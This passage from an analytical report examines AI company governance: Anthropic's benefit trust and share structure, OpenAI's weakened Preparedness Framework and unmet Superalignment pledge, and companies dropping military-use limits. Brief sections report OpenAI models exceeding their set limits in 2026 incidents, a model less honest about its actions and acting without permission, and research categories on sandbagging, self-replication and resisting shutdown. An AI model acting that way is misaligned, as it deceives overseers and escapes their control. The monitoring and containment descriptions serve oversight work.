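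The board later grew to seven seats, of which the trust fills four. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, lists who held them in early October 2026. The trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, held two of the other seats, and Yasmin Razavi, the investors' director, held the third.

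The vacancy mattered because it left the trust with three of the six directors. Under the certificate of incorporation then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties, so he would have decided the outcome if the trust's directors had disagreed with the other three about a dangerous model. The trustees went more than four months without the majority that Anthropic had promised them, while the company was preparing to list. Finding a good director takes time, and the trustees may not have expected a dispute.

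The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the directors they appoint can have one. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Hastings holds 9,410 shares as restricted stock units, that a charitable fund he set up had expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering, and that Liddell had a proposed purchase of $3 million. Such holdings are ordinary for directors of a listed company, and Hastings cannot spend the fund's money on himself. But Anthropic's 2023 explanation lists payment in stock among the things that push directors towards stockholders' financial interests, a tendency the trust was supposed to offset.

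### Reviews and briefings

Anthropic gave the trust further powers in version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, approves the reviewers, and receives briefings from the company.

These powers address a weakness of OpenAI's board in 2023, when directors depended on executives for information and did not trust what they heard. Briefings alone would not have helped much, since the same executives would have given them. An outside reviewer is more useful because it gives the trustees a second opinion, and their right to approve reviewers makes it harder for Anthropic to pick a lenient one.

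A critical review cannot stop a release, but it could give the trustees grounds to replace a director who ignored it. The trust's closest power to a veto is its right, introduced in version 3.0, to approve any Risk Report whose argument rests mainly on the dangers of competitors' models. Anthropic is likely to need that argument in a close race.

### What public investors bought

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed publicly on 26 October, describes a new share structure with five classes of common stock.

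| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and most other stockholders | One vote per share on general matters |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of all votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
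| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires a vote |

General matters include the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Because the Class F share always carries 50.1% of the vote, Anthropic can sell any amount of new stock without weakening the founders' control. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can normally direct the share, since each has one vote inside Founder LLC. Dario Amodei cannot direct it alone, which distinguishes Anthropic from companies that a single founder controls.

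The founders also own Class A shares, which give each of them about 1.6% of the total vote after the listing. If all seven voted the same way, they would have 50.1% plus 11.2%, or 61.3%. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A stock in the prospectus that they cannot swing a vote "regardless of how they vote".

The founders' special share will eventually expire. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which summarises the final prospectus, reports that this process starts once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, and then takes another 450 days. After that, holders of Class A stock will elect the three remaining directors, while the trust keeps its majority. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election at a time, which would slow a hostile takeover. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have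 gone, but he expects this to happen well after Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. The trust may therefore get full control only after the most important decisions have been made.

Until then, the trust has a narrow majority of four seats out of seven, and Mowshowitz describes one of the four as "trickier" than the rest. Anthropic writes that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors.

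The trust's majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need a fully independent committee for nominating directors. Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The exemption is based on the idea that a controlling stockholder can look after its own interests. It is an odd fit here because the trust exists partly to supervise the Amodeis, and the exemption lets one of them help nominate directors.

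### Who can change or end the trust

In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. It expected to make most changes with the trustees' agreement, but it included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained directors, because mistakes would then be less likely and the stakes higher. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) gives the threshold before November 2025 as 75% of the voting power, excluding the trust's own share and non-voting preferred stock. A second route depended on majorities of the founders' and investors' stock.

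The blog post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. This was a fair objection, since outsiders could not read the trust agreement. The certificate of incorporation was more reassuring. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that, under an earlier version, the Class T share would last until the trust chose to convert it. Anthropic also had to give the trust five days' notice before a transfer of shares carrying at least half the votes. In October 2026, loops examined a later version, which still required the trust's consent to a conversion, along with supermajorities of several other classes. Any way of overriding the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which loops wanted Anthropic to publish.

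Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees would vote with their Class E shares, which Anthropic allocates almost entirely in proportion to the stock each has pledged to charity. Stokel-Walker reports that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. The founders therefore cannot remove the trust with their 50.1% alone, but the people who could remove it are mostly insiders, whereas the earlier objection was about stockholders in general.

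If Mowshowitz's reading is right, Anthropic's executives and staff could defeat the trust by voting, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten a walkout to defeat their board. The Class E rule offers some protection, because employees who have given away much of their stock may care more about the mission than about the share price. But they also work for the founders, and many probably joined because they trusted the founders' judgement, so I would not assume that they would side with the trustees in a disagreement with the founders about safety.

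Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share passes to someone with no commitment to the mission. The directors would still have to follow the certificate's provisions on public benefit, but that would leave the company with roughly the same weak protection as any public benefit corporation.

### A dispute over delaying a model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a very profitable model. An outside review finds gaps in the safeguards, and the trustees want a six-month delay. The founders think the gaps are minor and, like most outside shareholders, want to release the model now. All seven board seats are filled.

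The trustees cannot order the delay, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they cannot directly dismiss the chief executive either. They have to work through the board. Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus giving such a decision to the board rather than management, but a board can ordinarily instruct a chief executive and dismiss one who refuses. If all four of the trust's directors agreed with the trustees, those directors could impose the delay by four votes to three. The founders could replace the other three directors, but would still have only three votes.

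The trustees would lose if a director they had appointed sided with the founders. They could remove that director and appoint another, but they would need a replacement ready. If they took as long as they did to fill the seat that fell vacant in May, the model would be on sale before the new director joined the board. Meanwhile, the founders could ask the employees to help them change the trust's powers.

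Outside shareholders would have no vote on the delay, but they could sell their shares or sue. At a company valuation of $1.5 trillion, the listing cut the minimum stake needed to sue from $30 billion to $2 million. A lawsuit would probably fail, because public benefit corporation law gives directors much discretion.

| Trustees | Founders | Outside shareholders | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
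| Delay | Release | Release | Delay, if all four trust directors hold firm and the employees do not help the founders override the trust |
| Release | Delay | Release | Delay, unless all four trust directors vote to release |
| Delay | Delay | Release | Delay |
| Release | Release | Delay | Release |

The outside shareholders' opinion does not decide the result in any row. The second row is also less balanced than it looks. The founders run the company, so they can delay a model by not finishing it, and the trustees would have to go to unusual lengths to force a release. The founders can therefore delay a model against the trust's wishes more easily than the trust can against theirs.

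### Does the structure protect the mission?

The structure protects the mission well against outside investors who want more profit and less caution. They cannot elect a majority of the board, and Anthropic warns them about its priorities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a draft prospectus in which Anthropic says its decisions may conflict with investors' "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Anthropic also tells them that it may delay or give up business opportunities for its public purpose.

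*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to experts, Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. Delaware law supports this view. It requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has served its purpose, but the board sets the objectives and chooses the standards. In its 2026 Public Benefit Report, Anthropic is therefore assessing itself against goals it chose. Its board could sincerely conclude that humanity benefits most if Anthropic stays ahead of less careful rivals, and that conclusion would justify almost any release.

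In 2023 Anthropic agreed that PBC law permits directors to consider the public without making them answer to it. It offered the trust as the remedy, since most directors would owe their seats to people who gain nothing from the share price. The trust is a good answer to the worry that directors will favour profit, but it does not supply a standard for judging their decisions. The trustees have as much room to interpret "the long-term benefit of humanity" as the directors do, and nobody outside the company elects them. Anthropic has also promised to put at least 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund and that its founders will give away 80% of their wealth. These promises reduce the incentive to chase profit but do not help anyone judge whether a model is safe.

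Some critics think the founders themselves are wrong about the mission. The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement accusing the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. Mowshowitz finds some support for this in the prospectus, where Anthropic describes AI that speeds up its own development as central to its business and says it would lose to rivals without it. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote for as long as enough of them remain, so Anthropic's mission depends heavily on their being right.

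The trust could act as a check, but so far it has mostly made appointments, choosing new trustees and putting Narasimhan and others on the board. It has not publicly removed a director or forced the company to hold back a model, and nobody has tested whether it would survive an attempt by the founders and employees to overrule it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

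Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model from November to January. Dario Amodei supported the delay, so the trustees did not have to impose it on him.

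## OpenAI's safety framework and research pledge

Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment in public, so anyone can compare the old text with the new. OpenAI did not change the wording of its best-known research pledge but, according to people who knew the project, never delivered what it had promised.

### The 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that was to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, who helped to dismiss Sam Altman four months later. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date, and in the same paragraph invited researchers to apply for jobs. The pledge gave them a good reason to apply, because experiments on large models need many specialised chips.

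Ten months later OpenAI closed the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received anything close to the promised amount. The team drew on the ordinary research budget, which OpenAI reset every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. It published research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage of chips delayed its more ambitious ideas. After Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other work.

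When he left, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever's influence. The sixth said the shortage had existed from the start.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman publicly thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They favoured rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was building over theoretical work on distant ones. That is a defensible view of research, but their reply, as Kahn reports it, did not address the 20% pledge.

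The pledge's wording offers OpenAI a better defence. OpenAI had promised the computing power "over the next four years" to the problem of alignment, not to one team, and expected many teams to contribute. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% of the July 2023 capacity in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total at the end. After ten months, the team would have been due roughly 17%, 4% or 1% of a year's capacity, respectively. Kahn's sources clearly rule out only that the team received 17%. If most of the computing power was due at the end, OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver it.

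But few researchers who joined because of the headline figure probably expected the last reading, and if OpenAI had meant to deliver most of the computing power later, it would have had little reason to close the team first. The pledge also became easier to meet as OpenAI grew, because it was a share of only the computing power the company had in July 2023.

Outsiders can detect a rewritten promise more easily than a broken one. Anyone with an old copy can spot a revision, but only people who had seen OpenAI's computing budgets could know that the team was getting less than it had been promised. They had reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI's exit agreements threatened former employees with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about that provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. The pledge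 would have been much easier to check if OpenAI had defined the 20%, set a yearly amount and reported what it spent.

### From the first Preparedness Framework to the second

OpenAI has revised its safety framework. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a trial version published that December, covered four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act on their own. OpenAI would grade each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both without and with safeguards. It could release a model only if the risk with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

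Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the trial version on 15 April 2025 and keeps only the top two levels, High and Critical. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical capability if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one. It had not yet specified the safeguards a Critical model would need, and promised to "halt further development" until it had.

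| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Risk with safeguards must be medium or lower | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk from High models |
| Further development | Risk with safeguards must be high or lower | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified the safeguards |
| Careless competitors | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions |
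| Testing during training | At least at every doubling of effective compute | At chosen points, if forecasts justify it |
| Independent checks | Outside auditors will check the test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible |
| Reports to the board | Monthly, without the board having to ask | The board's safety committee may require them |
| Emergency drills | Recommended at least once a year | Given lower priority |

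OpenAI improved the way it judges safeguards. Under the trial version, it would have repeated its capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. A model trained to refuse questions about viruses will do badly on a test about viruses, but that shows little about what a determined user could get out of it. OpenAI now looks for evidence about each safeguard, such as how often expert testers get past it. This is an adaptation, though it also replaces a fixed limit with a judgement about what is sufficient. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes that judgement. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the board can reverse the decision.

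OpenAI raised some thresholds and lowered others. In 2023, a model had Critical cyber capability if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction. The first test was so demanding that a model might never have met it. Version 2 lowers it to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so OpenAI has to act sooner.

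OpenAI relaxed the other Critical thresholds. Version 2 no longer counts a model as Critical for letting anyone at all make a known biological weapon. A model also used to be Critical if it could do AI research by itself, for example by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. Now it has to be a superhuman research scientist, or make AI advance five times as fast as it did in 2024 for several months. At that speed, an advance like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model would take four weeks, so roughly three such advances would occur in three months, before the model met the second test. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz had already considered the 2023 Critical thresholds too high.

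*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford study of how AI companies edit their frameworks, found 42 material changes between the two versions. OpenAI weakened or removed 30 commitments, strengthened two and added ten. Zhu counts a change that both strengthens and weakens a commitment as a weakening, which makes the balance look somewhat worse, but weakened or removed commitments still far outnumber strengthened ones.

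### The escape clause

Version 2 added an exception for competitors to the 2023 framework. In its change log, OpenAI presents this as part of an effort to "clarify" its focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists.

To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own requirements for that type of capability, but only if:

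- this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to prove it.

Unlike a developer using METR's original clause, OpenAI does not have to try every other remedy first or admit that its own work is no longer safe. Its promise to keep stronger safeguards than the other developer is useful when that developer is fairly careful, but requires little if someone has released a dangerous model with no safeguards. The condition about overall risk gets easier to meet as the number of dangerous models grows, because each additional one adds less to the total.

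OpenAI may not need the clause often. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group should consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The group can therefore accept weaker safeguards partly because similar models are already available, and OpenAI does not have to tell the public, as it would under the clause. When a model came close to the Critical level in 2026, OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements.

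### Derived models and outside testers

A footnote in version 2 exempts many models from new safety measures. If OpenAI has found that a model is below the High threshold, it will ordinarily require no additional measures for fine-tuned (further trained), distilled (smaller and taught by the original) or quantised (stored with less numerical precision) versions, unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

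This is sensible for quantised models, which are usually slightly worse copies of the original, but riskier for fine-tuned ones, because further training can add abilities. OpenAI wrote in version 2 that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. It promises to test derived models with "unexpectedly significant" gains, but it may have to test them to discover those gains. OpenAI's change log does not mention the footnote, which saves a company that releases models frequently a lot of repeated work.

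OpenAI also weakened its promises to outsiders. In 2023 it wrote that independent auditors would check its test results and that it would "continue to enable external research and government access". It now brings in outside testers if it decides a release warrants them and they are available. Zhu found that none of the change log's twelve items mentions the lost commitment on research and government access. OpenAI could have limited the promise of outside testing to High models, since qualified testers are few and using them every time might have delayed harmless releases. In practice, it has since gone further than either version. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 it agreed to let four outside organisations work inside its labs.

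One of OpenAI's reasons for version 2 was that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the new version came out shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, said automation had allowed it to strike "a good balance". Automated tests can be both faster and better, but that does not explain why a government should lose its promised access to a model.

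### The risks that moved

Version 2 applies the High and Critical rules only to "tracked" risks, which must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement qualify.

OpenAI made nuclear and radiological weapons a "research" category, which it studies without setting thresholds. It argues that it cannot properly test the danger by itself because the necessary knowledge is classified and the materials are hard to get. That is true, but it means that how strictly OpenAI guards against a danger depends partly on how easy the danger is to measure.

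OpenAI also split up the old category for models that act on their own. It still tracks self-improvement, but moved long-range autonomy and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown to the research categories. Moving self-replication out of the tracked group removed a trigger for stopping development. OpenAI also added two research categories for dangers that the first framework had barely covered, models that deliberately do badly on tests and models that undermine their own safeguards.

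In version 2, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It now deals with persuasion through rules on how its models behave and how customers may use them, because it does not think persuasion fits the definition of severe harm. In 2023 it had described a model at the Critical level of persuasion as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". That description may have been wrong, but OpenAI does not explain in version 2 why it changed its mind about that extreme case.

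### A second framework for regulators

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The legal framework is broader than the Preparedness Framework. It covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. It also restores persuasion as a risk, under the name "harmful manipulation", although OpenAI calls its work on that risk exploratory and has not set levels for it.

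However, the legal framework's section on safeguards omits the Critical rule. The top cyber tier is defined almost exactly as Critical is in version 2, but the section does not require OpenAI to halt development when a model reaches it. Instead, OpenAI can continue development if it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The legal framework is the one OpenAI has designated under California's law, and so the one whose breach could bring a fine, but the clearest promise to stop is in the other document.

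### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. None of its earlier models had exceeded the High level.

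Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its safety framework required. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, began to monitor everything the model did as an agent, and promised to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test it.

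If Astra was Critical, the framework required OpenAI to halt development, not just slow it, until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not specified them in the 16 months since it made that promise, though it had written that it expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model". OpenAI could reasonably answer that "cannot rule out" is not a finding that Astra was Critical. It could also answer that it let work continue only where the work met the new requirements, which could count as the missing specification. But a company that writes a standard in the same week it needs it is under pressure to choose one that some of its work can already pass, and the promise to halt was meant to remove that pressure.

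OpenAI still acted quickly and publicly on uncertain evidence, at some disadvantage to itself. It announced within a day that Astra might be dangerous, despite the pressure, described by Karnofsky, to find a model safe and so avoid a pause.

### Two pauses

Security incidents in July and September 2026, in which OpenAI's models went beyond the limits set for them, added to the pressure for new rules.

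OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, and many Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

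OpenAI also admitted that it had not been monitoring all training runs in which models used tools. It now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model it had rated High. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. The match with the 20% in the 2023 pledge is a coincidence, since that figure was a research budget. Because the monitoring is required for certain models, managers cannot refuse compute for it each quarter the way they refused Superalignment's requests.

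EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman presented the pause as keeping a commitment to step in when capabilities outpace safety. His description is accurate for the work on Astra, but Version 2 did not require OpenAI to pause training on models below the Critical level.

The second pause, which followed another incident, stopped training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models for 11 days from 20 September, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (IT之家). Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to the Russian report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* (The Insider). Version 2 requires only a review when safeguards do not work as expected.

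OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was less honest about its own actions than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to go ahead without permission. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praised the decision and OpenAI's openness about it. Altman called the cancellation normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. He may be right, and withholding a worse product takes less restraint than withholding a better one. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month by then, so only weeks had passed between OpenAI's warning about Astra and its release.

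### The rules since September

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring a safety case to continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough, like those that aviation and nuclear companies have to make. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those industries do.

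The guidelines call for written dissents, approval from senior leaders, and unalterable records of what models did. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. Mowshowitz thought they would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but not enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to be able to block a training run as well, so that the decision did not rest with a single level of management.

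By November, part of the proposal had become a rule. The Insider reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. A central system called Control Room can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. If it fails, it blocks all requests from the most advanced research models.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes the wider system. A model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. The most advanced models train without live internet access, and OpenAI continually has its strongest models try to break out of the containment so that staff can find weaknesses in it. OpenAI monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

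The November post is looser about who checks these decisions. OpenAI writes that its findings "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the nonprofit board's safety committee, which does not require either step for the new reviews during research. The post does not cancel Version 2's requirement to send the group a report on every covered model before release.

### Tightening or late compliance

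OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. The Free Press Journal reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and Constantin (2026) also described it as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI itself said it would "evolve" the framework to bring the new safeguards together. Neither its November post nor the recent items on its *Safety* news page as of 10 November announced a new version, so the April 2025 text still applies, with newer rules in a series of posts.

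Comparing those rules with version 2 shows which ones OpenAI already owed.

| Measure in 2026 | Did version 2 already require it? |
|---|---|
| Pausing Astra work that lacked adequate security | Yes, and a full halt if Astra was Critical |
| Specifying safeguards for Critical models | Yes, before development could continue |
| Monitoring tool use when training High models | Not specifically |
| Two-week pause for models near release | Not for models below Critical |
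| The September pause | No, only a review of the safeguards |
| Safety cases for research with agents | No |
| Training without live internet access | No, this was only an example of a possible safeguard |

The first two measures are late compliance. OpenAI had known since April 2025 that it would need safeguards for Critical models, but it began to define them only when it thought it might have one. Most of the remaining measures tighten the framework in response to evidence. In Version 2, OpenAI assumed that most of the danger from a High model would come after people started to use it, but the incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing. Extending the safeguards to those stages is an adaptation because it serves the framework's original purpose better.

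In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", ITPro reports. The allegation fits the missing standard for Critical models and the earlier gaps in monitoring better than it fits the pauses, which delayed the company's most valuable work. But the pauses followed an incident, so they do not show how careful OpenAI would have been if nothing had gone wrong.

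OpenAI can drop the newer rules more easily than it adopted them, because the framework's procedure for changes does not clearly apply to rules announced in a post. Adding them to a third version of the framework would help, provided that version also keeps the promise to halt. OpenAI could fairly replace that promise with detailed safeguards for Critical models, since the promise was meant to last only until those safeguards existed. But if the new safeguards only list what the company was already doing, OpenAI will have given up its clearest commitment to stop.

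## Limits on military use at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all promised not to sell AI for certain military uses. Such promises ought to be easier to keep than a safety framework because they require no capability tests. OpenAI deleted its ban on military use in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Anthropic refused to give up two limits in February 2026, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security.

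| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier limits | No military use or weapons development | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, among other limits |
| What changed | Dropped the military ban and kept a rule on weapons | Dropped both | Offered to drop most of the others and kept these two |
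| Where the limits stood | A web page of usage policies | Published principles | Terms that the Pentagon's suppliers had accepted |
| How the public learned | A news site noticed the edit | Journalists compared old and new pages | Both sides argued in public |

### OpenAI's deleted ban

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies forbade activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI then replaced the page with one that dropped the ban on military use, though users still could not harm people with its service or "develop or use weapons". OpenAI did not announce the deletion and said it had rewritten the page to make it clearer and more readable. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the deletion two days later. According to Palazzolo's *ChatGPT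 Coming To an Army Near You*, the change had gone mostly unnoticed until then.

OpenAI said it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. A spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said it was unclear whether the old ban on "military" use allowed such work. That is a fair reason to revise the rule, because the ban appeared in a list of physically dangerous activities and securing software is not physically dangerous.

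OpenAI could have added an exception for defensive cybersecurity, but it removed the whole ban. Its spokesperson would not tell The Intercept whether the remaining rule on harm covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the new wording allowed OpenAI to support military operations as long as it did not work directly on weapons. She called it disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command systems around it. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the firm Trail of Bits, pointed out that OpenAI now emphasised compliance with the law, and that much of warfare is lawful.

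OpenAI's defence work then grew quickly. In December 2024 it agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It announced another Pentagon deal on 27 February 2026, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

OpenAI has since adopted narrower limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes principles that the company published in July 2026. Thirty months earlier, the company still banned military use. OpenAI now says its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions.

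### Google's list of applications it would not pursue

Google adopted its limits under pressure from its staff. It had developed AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the following month. Digital Trends put the number of signatures at more than 4,000 and noted reports that Google had agreed not to renew the contract.

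On 7 June 2018 Google published seven AI principles, which it called "concrete standards". It also listed four kinds of technology it would not design or deploy:

- technology likely to cause overall harm, unless Google believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons, and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help to injure them;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
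- technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google said it would still work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The head of its cloud business acknowledged that the company would have to forgo some government contracts (Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*). The weapons pledge was less strict than it sounded, because Google could have argued that the main purpose of software for analysing drone footage was something other than injuring people.

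Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. That day Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, published *Responsible AI*, a post that also introduced a new version of DeepMind's safety framework. They justified the new principles by saying that AI had grown from a research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and standards bodies had published common rules for it. They also cited a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win, and they wanted companies and governments with democratic values to work together on national security.

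In their post, Hassabis and Manyika did not mention that Google had removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance. Bloomberg's reporters confirmed the removal from screenshots of the old page, and when they asked Google about it, a spokesperson sent them the post (Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*).

The reasons in the post could justify some weapons work for democratic governments, though Google could have made an exception for them and kept the ban for everyone else. The post does not explain why Google also dropped its commitment on surveillance. That commitment ruled out only surveillance that violated international norms, and a company with the values Hassabis and Manyika describe would lose little by keeping it.

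In the same post, Google still promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. Both phrases come from the 2018 list, and they leave Google more room for interpretation than the two items it dropped, each of which named a kind of product.

Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch condemned the decision. The Alphabet Workers Union, which represents some of Google's staff, objected that the company had not consulted its employees or the public. Senator Edward Markey complained in a public letter that the closest the post came to acknowledging the change was a vague commitment to pursue AI "responsibly". Google did not restore the pledges. In July 2025, Google and Anthropic each won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

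### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic had sought military work from the start of its dealings with the government. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, describes Anthropic as the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

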